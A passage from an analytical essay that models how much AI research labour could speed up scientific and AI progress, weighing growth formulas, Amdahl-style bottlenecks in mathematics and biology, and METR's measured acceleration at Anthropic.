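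3. Together, effort rises by a factor of 21.5 × 29, or about 620.

Research effort is unlikely to jump 21.5-fold all at once, so they also work out how fast it would have to grow if it rose smoothly. They get around 100% a year, or about 1,000-fold over the decade.

The formula can also be rearranged to show how much work a century of progress takes. *A*^*β* rises each year by an amount proportional to *S*^*λ*, so one can simply add up the yearly contributions. Over the next hundred years, with human effort growing at 4%, they would come to about 640 times what today's researchers contribute in a year. If the number of researchers stayed at today's level, the same progress would take 640 years. How soon it happens depends on how fast effort grows:

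| Growth of total research effort | Time for a century of ordinary progress |
|---|---|
| 4% a year, as now | 100 years |
| Doubling every year | 11 years |
| Fivefold a year | 5.5 years |
| 25-fold a year | 3 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative projection is the fivefold row. They assume that AI reaches parity when a lack of power stops training runs from growing, and that each year the computing available for inference doubles and efficiency improves 2.5-fold. Research effort would then rise by a factor of 5¹⁰, or about 10⁷, in the decade after parity. They report that technology would become about 50 times as advanced, which they equate with more than 300 years of progress. Solving the formula with their values, starting from today's effort, gives about 33 times and 280 years, so both calculations give centuries of progress in a decade.

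The conservative projection, a 10⁷-fold increase, is a thousand times more than is needed, even with the paper's tenfold allowance for experiments and equipment. (In one place the paper gives this projection as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match its table.) The paper also sketches a version of the formula in which thinking accounts for 70% of research effort, physical inputs account for the rest, and the physical inputs don't grow. By the same reasoning, thinking would then have to grow about 7,400-fold, which is still within the paper's allowance.

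The exact values matter surprisingly little. If *λ* were 1, the 620 would become 290, and if it were 0.5, it would become 2,900. The value of *β* doesn't affect the result, provided that past growth was steady, because a higher *β* makes progress harder by the same amount in the next century and in the accelerated decade.

### Copies, speed and expertise

Some of the special advantages of AI systems raise research speed more than others. Under the formula, ten times as many copies raise it by a factor of 10^0.75, or 5.6. But if the same researchers did everything ten times faster, including their experiments, they would do ten years' work in each calendar year, and research speed would rise tenfold. Matching that increase by adding copies would take 21.5 times as many. MacAskill and Moorhouse count a faster researcher simply as more research effort, so they undervalue AI on this point.

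But speed also costs money. With Anthropic's fast mode (up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price per token), a laboratory with a fixed budget could run only 1/(2 × 2.5), or a fifth, as many copies. Its rate of progress would change by a factor of 2.5 × 0.2^0.75, or about 0.75, a loss of a quarter. For the laboratory to break even, the price per token could rise by no more than about 36%. Running fewer, faster copies makes more sense the more that copies get in each other's way. If *λ* were 0.5 instead of 0.75, the laboratory would gain about 12%.

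It is less obvious whether expertise should count as more research effort or as an increase in *α*. Research effort is counted in human equivalents, so an AI system as good as ten people counts as ten. If every AI researcher became ten times as productive in this sense, research speed would again rise by a factor of 5.6. That seems right for a system that only gets through more work. A system that chose better problems for everyone would be more like an increase in *α*, and a tenfold increase in *α* would speed up research tenfold.

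Expertise could also change *λ*. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect arises because the most able people go into research first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. Copying an AI system doesn't lower average ability, since every copy is as able as the first. If that brought *λ* halfway to 1, ten times as many copies would make research 7.5 times as fast. But copies' shared blind spots may make them duplicate each other's work more than people do. Neither effect has a reliable estimate for AI systems.

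### If extra copies help much less

The biggest uncertainty is whether *λ* stays constant. If it does, each tenfold increase in effort multiplies research speed by 5.6, whether the world goes from one million researchers to ten million or from one trillion to ten trillion, though nobody has observed research at anything like the larger scale.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse give an alternative that they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers would first take on the work that is easiest to divide. What remained would be harder and harder to do in parallel, until extra researchers had almost nothing useful to do. To represent this, they replace the formula with

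growth of technology = *θ* × ln *S*,

where *θ* (theta) is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of effort now adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it.

They choose the units so that a small increase in effort today has the same effect as under the original formula. This requires 1/ln *S* = 0.75, so ln *S* starts at 1.33. If technology now grows by 1.5% a year, *θ* is about 0.011. Multiplying effort by 10⁷ adds 16.1 to ln *S*, making it 17.5, and growth rises to about 20% a year, or 13 times the starting rate. Under the original formula, the same increase in effort would multiply growth by (10⁷)^0.75, or nearly 180,000.

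The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Research would run 180,000 times faster only if all the effort arrived at once, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. With effort growing fivefold a year, the original formula settles at about 50% growth a year, or 40 times the normal rate. It is fairer to compare how many years of ordinary progress fit into a decade:

| Growth of research effort | Original formula | Logarithm, ideas get no harder | Logarithm, ideas get harder |
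|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 81 | 36 | 24 |
| Fivefold a year | 280 | 70 | 38 |
| 11-fold a year | 460 | 100 | 46 |
| 25-fold a year | 660 | 130 | 53 |

The footnote's version ignores fishing out, yet it still requires 11-fold growth every year to fit a century of progress into a decade. The last column includes fishing out, with *β* at 2.4, and even 25-fold growth then gives only about half a century of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept in the footnote that on such assumptions "the case no longer seems clear". This is a large concession, because their main argument depends on having several orders of magnitude to spare, and a logarithmic relationship uses up that margin very quickly.

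But the logarithmic formula can't be right as it stands. It gives zero growth when research effort is about a quarter of today's level. If effort has grown 4% a year, it was at that level in the early 1990s, when research was plainly producing results. Using ln(1 + *S*) avoids this problem, and 10⁷ times the effort then raises growth about 26-fold instead of 13-fold. The truth could easily lie between the two formulas.

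Historical data won't settle the question. Research effort has risen only about 20-fold since 1930, and over a range that small, a flattening *λ* is hard to distinguish from ideas getting harder to find.

An experiment with AI agents could be much more informative. A company could give groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of the same model the same large collection of open problems and the same amount of time. Suppose the group of 1,000 achieved 5.6 times as much as the group of 100. The group of 10,000 should then achieve 32 times as much as the smallest group if *λ* is constant, but only about ten times as much if the returns are logarithmic. Scoring the results by importance would be the main difficulty, since ten minor theorems may be worth less than one major one.

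Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. The gains may well depend on the field. When OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 mathematics problems, no attempt had to wait for another, so twice the computing power could have covered nearly twice as many problems. Extra copies of a model would have much less to do on a single theory that takes fifty steps, each building on the last.

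### How fast AI research effort is growing

All of these calculations depend on how fast AI research effort grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse put this at 25-fold a year, combining a tenfold fall in running costs with a 2.5-fold rise in computing for inference. Both figures have since gone up.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The rate varies widely between tests. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of scoring 75% on an exam in PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates for two sets of mathematics problems, with costs falling 24.5-fold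 a year for one and only 3.2-fold for the other.

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the raw capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Agents work with long texts, so they depend more on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips than on its arithmetic speed.

Multiplying 13 by 4.6 to get 60-fold annual growth in AI research effort would count better chips twice, because they are one reason the price of running a model has fallen. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much computing each year. Dividing the 2.6-fold growth in raw capacity by 1.49 leaves about 1.75-fold growth from having more dollars' worth of chips, and 13 × 1.75 is about 23. Using Epoch AI's longer-run estimate, that total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, the result would be 29. The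 paper's 25-fold estimate therefore still looks about right. With the slowest of the price estimates, 3.2-fold, the result is between five and six, about the same as the conservative projection.

This growth is in what AI systems could do overall, and only part of that capacity will go to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research's share stays constant. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI warned that if trends continue, computing will soon be scarce, particularly for agents, and that access to the most capable models will become more expensive. A drug company would then have to outbid customers who want agents for other work. It might be able to afford to, since research is among the more valuable things an agent can do.

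Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing power produced over the following two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models. If there were 100 million agents and a tenth of them did research, there would be as many AI researchers as the world's ten million human researchers, though not necessarily as much research effort. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that in November it tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

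Growth might not continue at this pace for a decade after parity. The online version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that scaling up models might begin to bring smaller and smaller improvements. The two components could also slow down together, because companies would have less reason to buy chips if efficiency stopped improving.

AI systems could also keep the growth going by improving AI software themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of both training and running language models doubles about every six months, and that this is probably faster than the research effort behind it is growing. If so, AI software would be more like chips than corn in the formula, and doubling the effort would more than double efficiency. The paper also notes that close to half of all classes of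 algorithms barely improved over several decades, so language models may be a lucky exception or may just be new. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the chance of a self-sustaining loop at about 50%.

### What economists dispute

Much of the criticism concerns the data behind *β*. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that total factor productivity should never be used to measure innovation. It is a crude measure, since it is whatever growth remains after economists have accounted for labour and equipment. A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. If each researcher adds the same absolute amount every year, the percentage falls as technology advances, and ideas appear to get harder to find even though each researcher's output is unchanged.

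These are good objections to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but they weaken the estimate for AI much less. A century of progress in a decade means reaching in ten years the technology that people would otherwise have reached in a hundred, and this doesn't depend on the units used to measure technology. That is also why *β* drops out of the calculation. The estimate does assume that past progress was steady. If innovation has been slowing down, the next century contains less progress than the formula assumes, and AI could get through it sooner. If innovation has been speeding up, the next century contains more, and AI could take longer.

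*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* disputes the view that the falling return on research is inherent in ideas. The 2017 version of Bloom and colleagues' paper mentions another possible cause, which is that established firms do more "defensive" research to protect their market position. Whether AI systems could avoid the decline depends on its cause. AI researchers working for the same firms would also do defensive research, and in larger amounts. But if people produce less because they spend more time applying for grants, AI systems could avoid most of that work, and the formula would underestimate them.

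Treating overall progress as an average across fields raises a different problem, which MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote. When a sector becomes much more productive, its prices may fall so far that it shrinks as a share of the economy. American farming used to be one of the country's largest employers, but after huge gains in productivity it produces less than 1% of national income. If the same happened to every field that AI accelerated, measured productivity would increasingly reflect the other fields.

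MacAskill and Moorhouse can reply that they care about new technologies and the problems they bring, whether or not these show up in economic statistics. That is reasonable, but they estimated their formula's values from productivity across the whole economy. A decade that produced a century's worth of mathematics but little new medicine would therefore not amount to the century of progress that the formula describes.

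## What limits the speed-up, and what has been measured

Speeding up one part of a job saves only the time that part used to take. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed this out in 1967, and *Amdahl's law* turns it into a formula. If a share *s* of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes *N* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and nothing can shorten 10 of them. If the work in the other 90 days goes ten times faster, it takes 9 days, so the project takes 19 days and the speed-up is 5.3. If that work goes 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 days and the speed-up is 9.2. Even if it took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

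### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that extra AI agents can't speed up insight. Liang models a task as a series of decisions. A fraction *ν* (nu) of them are novel, meaning that an agent can't reliably predict what its user would want, so the user has to decide. People also have to check and correct some of the agent's other work. Human effort therefore grows in proportion to the size of the task, although better agents lower the effort per decision.

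Dario Amodei has predicted that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. Liang thinks Amdahl's law explains this figure. If about 90% of scientific labour is routine, and 10% is a chain of insights that each depend on the one before, research can go at most ten times faster. This limit allows a century of progress in ten years but not in five, which would require the chain to be no more than 5% of the work. Liang assumes the 10% figure and doesn't measure it.

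The tenfold limit applies to extra copies of an AI system, because a thousand copies can't start on an insight that depends on a result nobody has yet. Faster thinking might still shorten the chain. Liang accepts this, noting that a system that thinks 100 times faster than a person could get through a year of consecutive insights in a few days. In the 100-day project, a system that reaches insights five times faster than a person would cut the 10 days to 2:

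| Speed-up of the other 90 days | Total with insight at human speed | Total with insight five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19 days (5.3 times faster) | 11 days (9.1 times) |
| 100 times | 10.9 days (9.2 times) | 2.9 days (34 times) |
| No limit | 10 days (10 times) | 2 days (50 times) |

Copies may also help more than Liang allows. Researchers spend much of the time before an insight on ideas that don't work. If there are 100 candidate ideas and each takes a day to try, one person will need about 50 days on average to find the right one, but 100 copies working in parallel will need one day. The next insight still has to wait for this one, but the wait is much shorter. This only works if someone can list the candidates in advance and recognise the right one.

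Another solution Liang names is for agents to learn during a task. Decisions that were novel at the start would then become routine, and human effort would grow much more slowly than the task. No current system learns well during a task.

### Mathematics: checking and digesting

Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or for a laboratory to be free. They are increasingly limited by the work that comes after a proof is found. Terence Tao has worried that mathematics will end up with more proofs than people can take in.

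AI has sped up checking proofs far more than digesting them. Digesting a proof means working out why the theorem is true, what else the method can do and which parts are worth teaching to students. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about a day to confirm but may take years to understand.

The amount of reading is still manageable, but it won't be for long if output grows with AI research effort. At a week per manuscript, one mathematician would need about 14 working years to read the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October, but a few hundred could do it in a few weeks. If output grew 25-fold each year, a similar release would contain about 18,000 manuscripts after one year and about 450,000 after two.

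It is less clear that this slows mathematics down. An AI system can use a theorem as soon as Lean has verified its proof, whether or not anyone understands the proof. But digesting proofs does produce new results, as it did when mathematicians simplified the unit distance construction. If AI systems also become good at simplifying proofs in this way, mathematics could continue at full speed while people understand a shrinking share of it.

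### AI research: computing for experiments

AI researchers can think of many more changes to a model than they have chips to test. In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, and that each copy thought 30 times faster than a person. This would multiply the amount of thinking by 900. In this scenario, the copies would run on additional chips, and the computing available for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

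| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time it would take in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
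| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

All of these are far below the 164 that a constant *λ* of 0.75 would give for a 900-fold increase in research effort, although that formula assumes that equipment keeps up with the researchers. One interviewee said experiments were already queueing for chips, so more ideas would mainly make the queue longer.

The researchers disagreed most about how much more AI could learn from the same chips. One thought the experimental part of a project would go 5% faster if no experiment ever had a bug, while two others thought it would go two to five times faster. The range is partly explained by their counting an experiment that answers a misguided question as a bug. Their estimates of the speed-up from running experiments at a smaller scale whenever possible ranged from 5% faster to ten times faster. Small experiments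 use few chips, and the main delay is writing the code, so AI could run many more of them. But some methods work only in large models. Training on human preferences, for example, might not have improved GPT-2, so a small test could have led researchers to drop one of the most useful methods of the decade.

Five people are a very small sample, and Forethought found them through its own contacts. It thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Their estimates also predate the first reasoning models.

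In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland proposed a thought experiment about *slow corporations* to test intuitions about this limit. Imagine an AI company that has one week for its research instead of a year, and fewer and less able researchers, but enough chips to do as much computing in that week as an ordinary company does in a year. If computing were all that mattered, the slow company would make as much progress as the ordinary one. Most people would expect it to make much less, since its staff would barely have time to look at one set of results before planning the next. If they are right, thinking time matters even when total computing is fixed, and a company whose researchers had 50 years' worth of thinking time in one calendar year should make much more progress than an ordinary company.

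The doubtful step in the thought experiment is inferring the effect of more thinking from the effect of less. A restaurant with ten ovens and one cook would serve very few meals, but this doesn't mean that a thousand cooks would serve a hundred times as many as ten cooks do. The thought experiment would mislead in this way only if today's AI companies were near the point where extra thinking stops helping. That is plausible, because companies balance their staff and chips. A company with far too few researchers for its chips would hire more, so we should expect both to be scarce. The thought experiment is good evidence that computing isn't the only limit today, but weaker evidence about what would happen after a 900-fold increase in thinking.

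### Biology: growth, trials and approvals

Faster thinking doesn't speed up biological processes. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, and a mouse needs about three months to go from conception to having its own young. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, and a regulator then has to review the results.

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divided biomedical research into nine tasks. Carrying out experiments is the only physical task, and the other eight, such as forming hypotheses and analysing data, are mainly cognitive. They estimated from a literature review that the AI of the time could speed up research about twofold, and that future AI could speed up physical tasks by as much as 25 times and cognitive tasks by as much as 100 times.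 They considered only existing ways of doing research, and not the possibility that simulations could replace some experiments.

These upper estimates are for individual tasks and don't apply to waiting time that nobody can shorten. At the highest estimates, a 100-week project split equally between cognitive and laboratory work would take 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 weeks, which is 40 times faster. If 10 of the 100 weeks were spent waiting for animals to grow, and the rest were split equally between the two kinds of work, the project would take 0.45 + 1.8 + 10 = 12.25 weeks, which is about eight times faster. With 30 weeks of waiting, it would be about three times faster.

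Hebenstreit and colleagues also consulted eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and carrying out experiments. They found large gains more plausible in writing, reviewing and publishing papers. All eight thought that getting scientists to adopt the new tools would be a serious bottleneck. Publishing sooner would help other researchers a little, but if a study takes three years and review takes another six months, instant publication would make the whole process only 17% faster.

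### How far thinking can replace equipment

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, that AI could design better experiments, and that it could learn more from existing data.

Averaging speed-ups makes sense across separate fields, but not across the stages of one project. A new medicine reaches patients only when the chemistry, cell biology, factory and trial are all finished. A century of progress in chemistry would leave more drugs waiting for trials without making the trials any shorter.

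Mouse breeding offers a precedent that strengthens the argument about better experiments. To move a gene from one strain of mouse into another, biologists used to crossbreed for about ten generations, which takes two and a half years. They can now test the DNA of each litter and breed only from the pups that most resemble the receiving strain, which reduces the work to about five generations. This halves the time, even though the mice breed no faster. Such savings are limited because the work still needs at least one generation.

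AlphaFold, which was trained on decades of published protein structures, is the best example of learning from old data. Few fields have such a large and well-organised collection, though, and AI systems can't use old data to answer questions about things nobody has measured.

In the version of MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth formula that allows for physical inputs,

research effort = thinking^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3.

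Without this adjustment, a tenfold speed-up needs 21.5 times as much thinking. If laboratories and equipment don't grow at all, it needs 21.5^(1/0.7), or about 80, times as much. That is 3.7 times the first figure, a modest increase given that thinking may grow 25-fold in a year.

But this form of the equation assumes that thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. Amdahl's law assumes the opposite about some of the work. Here are both, with Amdahl's law on the generous assumption that the other 90% of the work speeds up as much as thinking does:

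| Increase in thinking | Speed-up with the adjusted formula | Speed-up if 10% of the work can't go faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 80-fold | 10 times | 9 times |
| 1,000-fold | 38 times | 9.9 times |
| Millionfold | 1,400 times | 10 times |

The two are fairly close up to an 80-fold increase, so evidence from the next year or two may not show which is right. The last row of the formula is hard to believe for cell biology, because it implies that today's laboratories would produce 1,400 years of results in a year. It is easier to believe for fields where thinking can replace most experiments.

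Equipment can also change. One of Forethought's interviewees thought the best use of abundant AI labour would be to get physical feedback faster, for example by designing laboratories quite different from those built for people. Building them would take time and money, but they would directly speed up the slow part of the work.

### Inside Anthropic

The best measurement of a speed-up so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

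Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August to October. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 this number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

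The estimate depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise constant rate of progress. The internal models released since then make that explanation much harder to believe. But when METR included other developers' models, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

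AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. People developed the method behind reasoning models, and METR's baseline period includes months before the first ones came out. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, though it is confident that training compute didn't grow any faster. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

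Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions. It acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free tokens for the work. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

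### What a doubling implies

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reach the same figure, and stress that this is much more impressive than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Her calculation goes roughly like this:

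1. Models improve because of more training compute and because of better methods. Compute is growing no faster than before, so better methods must account for all of the acceleration. If compute and methods used to contribute equally, progress in methods has to triple for the total to double (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing hasn't sped up, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, which is four to nine.
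3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months labour has to rise further. Cotra puts the total at about tenfold.

She compares this to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less. Anthropic's staff report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

The close match between 10 and 12 is less reassuring than it looks, because Cotra's figure depends heavily on the equal weights in the second step. If labour had a weight of only one third, she would have to cube the factor instead of squaring it, giving 8 to 27 before allowing for harder ideas. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Liang cites a controlled trial by METR in 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them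 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but nobody has shown that programmers' self-assessment has improved as much. METR had trouble repeating the trial because programmers refused to work without AI.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the strong view, held by some economists, that a shortage of computing for experiments would prevent extra labour from doing much. He adds that it doesn't rule out a shortage later, which he always considered more plausible. By Amdahl's law, if AI has made the work 1.7 times as fast, the share that can't speed up is at most 1/1.7, or 59%, so the evidence still fits a limit of either twofold or a hundredfold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis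 of this.

Under Cotra's assumptions, with equal weights, 900 times as much labour would make progress in methods 30 times as fast (the square root of 900) and overall progress about 15 times as fast. This overall speed-up is near the top of the range given by the researchers Forethought interviewed, though it would fall as easy ideas ran out.

### More output and more progress

Companies often describe the effect of AI in terms of output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Researchers use code to make progress, but an eightfold increase in code doesn't necessarily mean they learn eight times as much.

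The METR researcher Thomas Kwa has tried to work out what the extra code implies. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that each project needs fixed amounts of coding and of other work. If coding became instantaneous, they could do twice as many projects, which would take only twice as much code. Code output rose eightfold, so one of these assumptions must be wrong. The other work may have sped up too, in which case the company is doing much more research. Or engineers may be writing code that wasn't worth writing before, such as extra tests and tools that one person uses once. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his analysis. Whoever is right, a count of lines can't show whether the company is doing much more research or writing more code for each project.

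Liang cites 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams at other companies. Developers using AI wrote more code, but their companies delivered finished software no faster, presumably because reviewing and coordinating the extra work took up the time that AI saved.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the percentage refers to working time, and Claude did its share instantly while people spent the time they saved on the rest, research would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Most of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI would then have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead. This is consistent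 with METR's finding that AI can't yet, entirely on its own, make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

METR's index is a better measure than either of these because it tracks how good the models are, and the purpose of the research is to improve them. But it covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum scores on the tests.

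Outside AI, there seems to be no comparable measurement for a whole field, and most of the evidence concerns single tasks. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a system that writes an encyclopedia-style scientific article in 8 minutes, 75 to 300 times faster than human editors, who take 10 to 40 hours. However, laboratories are rarely held up by a lack of such articles. Measured speed-ups in laboratory work are usually smaller. A robotic system made a set of 20 chemical compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. A protein engineering project that would normally have taken 6 to 12 months took six months, including shipping delays, and its developers thought better planning could have cut this to two.

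The nearest thing to a measurement of progress comes from drug development, where a result is a compound ready for the next stage. Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed industry reports of 25% to 50% savings in time and cost before that stage, which makes the work 1.3 to 2 times as efficient. One company reported going from the start of discovery to a candidate drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, in 18 months instead of the usual five or six years. If trials and approvals then took another eight years, the whole process would have fallen from about 13.5 years to 9.5, making it 1.4 times as fast.
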